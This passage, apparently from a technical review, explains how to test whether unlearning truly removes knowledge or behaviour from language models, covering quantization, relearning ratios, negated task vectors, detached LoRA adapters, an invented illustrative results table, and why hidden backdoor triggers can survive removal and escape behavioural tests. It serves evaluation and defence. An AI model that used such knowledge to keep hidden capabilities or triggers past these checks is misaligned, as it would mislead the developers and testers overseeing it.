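Newer methods can resist rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit compression did reduce general ability somewhat.

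A model that passes this test still needs a relearning test. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a model's score on the target from 78.9 to zero. Neither 4-bit compression nor worked examples in the prompt brought the score back, but relearning restored it to 78.2.

### Measuring relearning

A relearning test has to distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning it again. To do this, Deeb and Roger divided a set of facts into five groups. After making the model unlearn all five, they retrained it on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth (157). Knowing one fact didn't help anyone guess another, so correct answers on the fifth group had to come mostly from knowledge still in the weights.

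For facts from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. For invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning, it recovered less than 35% with two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods came close to that baseline.

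This suggests that knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, but the evidence comes from one dataset. Unlearning can still hide fine-tuned knowledge instead of removing it. In a stress test, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them using only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

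Later work compares the speed of relearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, gives the unlearned model and a reference the same training budget, and tests both on questions that don't appear in the relearning data. Only systematically faster recovery counts as evidence of leftover knowledge, because almost any model will learn the material with enough training. A simple summary is

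relearning ratio = steps needed by the edited model / steps needed by the reference

A method meets the relearning part of the durability standard if its ratio is near 1, and fails if the ratio is well below 1. In the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the ratio relative to strict data filtering was 1 for deleting the removable part of the model and about 0.14 for unlearning after training.

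A damaged model may also relearn slowly, which would make the removal look more durable than it is. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when these matched its general ability. Late in relearning, their model progressed like one trained with a weaker filter, so part of its early resistance may have come from being slightly less capable overall.

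The same kind of test works for behaviours. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how toxic a model's text becomes after fine-tuning on either 10 examples of the target behaviour or 1,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary examples matter because users often fine-tune models for harmless reasons. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples undid most of the effect of one well-known method.

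Such fast recovery has two main explanations, and both may be right. The survey describes research which found that standard unlearning leaves a model at a sharp point in the loss landscape, where a small change in the weights reverses the unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mainly changes the strongest components of a model's internal activations, which relearning easily restores. Unlearning that changed the weaker components lasted longer.

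The tester should try several learning rates and report the fastest recovery. Fine-tuning on data related to the target is the most demanding test. In *RepSelect* (2026), which proposes a more durable unlearning method, rounding and harmless fine-tuning recovered at most 0.1 points, and no attack recovered more than fine-tuning on target-related data for any method.

### What researchers have tested on negated and detached models

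There appears to be no published relearning test of a negated model, or of a base model after its LoRA adapter is detached. The missing LoRA test matters little, because a model with its adapter cleanly detached is the base model and will relearn at the same speed. In the closest experiment, Shilov and colleagues deleted dedicated parts of the model rather than a LoRA adapter.

Negated language models have done poorly in other tests. In *MUSE*, negation left the model's knowledge of the news it was meant to forget almost unchanged. On the Harry Potter books, the model's score for copying the text fell only from 99.8 to 99.7. These results contradict the paper's introduction, in which Shi and colleagues call task vectors especially effective.

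The set-up was unfavourable because the model had already learned the material before they trained it further to compute τ. With a copying score of 99.8, it had almost nothing left to learn, and negation works worst in that case. Khan and Sohel also found that negation didn't make their model forget, so their rounding test can't show whether successful negation would survive compression.

Evidence from other methods suggests that a successfully negated model would probably relearn the behaviour faster than a model that never had it. Negation starts from weights that support the behaviour and moves them a limited distance, and even a model that imitated a reference almost perfectly relearned quickly. None of the relearning experiments used negation, so this is an inference, and λ might affect the outcome.

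### Reading a results table

Suppose an adapter makes a model insult users, which its base model rarely does. One developer detaches the adapter. Another has only the merged model, so they train a copy of it on more insults and subtract the resulting task vector. A tester who has the original base model uses it as the reference. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Insults, target prompts | Insults, reworded or translated | General questions correct | Gives blunt criticism when asked | Examples needed to reach 50% insults |
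|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the adapter | 62% | 58% | 71% | 80% | 0 |
| Base (reference) | 1% | 1% | 72% | 84% | 400 |
| Adapter detached | 1% | 1% | 72% | 84% | 400 |
| Merged model, negated | 1% | 9% | 69% | 61% | 60 |

The detached model should match the base in every column, apart from random variation in sampling. A clear difference would mean that the base weights had changed or that another adapter was still active.

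The negated model still insults users in 9% of reworded or translated conversations, although the two removals look equally good in the target column. The behaviour is therefore absent only on the original kind of prompt. On general questions, the model's score is 96% of the reference's, which would be within a 5% limit. But after the edit it gives blunt criticism much less often, and the developer wanted to keep that neighbouring behaviour.

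The relearning ratio is 60/400, or 0.15, so the model fails the durability standard as well. If the ratio had been 350/400, the tester would need to repeat the training with different random seeds before drawing a conclusion. Once the developer has fixed the reworded cases, the negated model might still be acceptable behind a company's own interface, where users can't fine-tune it. It would be misleading to publish the weights and claim that the behaviour is gone.

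### Unknown triggers

A model could behave perfectly on every prompt in any finite behavioural test and still misbehave on one phrase outside it. Testing a million of the 125 trillion possible three-token triggers would cover one in 125 million. A confidence limit such as the 1.5% above doesn't rule out a trigger either, because it only bounds how often the behaviour appears on prompts like those in the test, and an attacker picks a trigger that almost never appears in such prompts.

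Negation gives little reason to expect that an unknown trigger has stopped working. To a first approximation, it changes the score of an output by −λτ·∇f(x). If the examples used to compute τ never contained the trigger, subtracting λτ may barely change the weights that connect the trigger to the attacker's output. The relearning test can also miss the trigger, because it measures how quickly the visible behaviour returns. Deeb and Roger similarly acknowledge that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

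Detaching the adapter removes this doubt for triggers that only the adapter contained. We know this from the unchanged base weights, not from the model's answers. A trigger planted in the base model would still be there.
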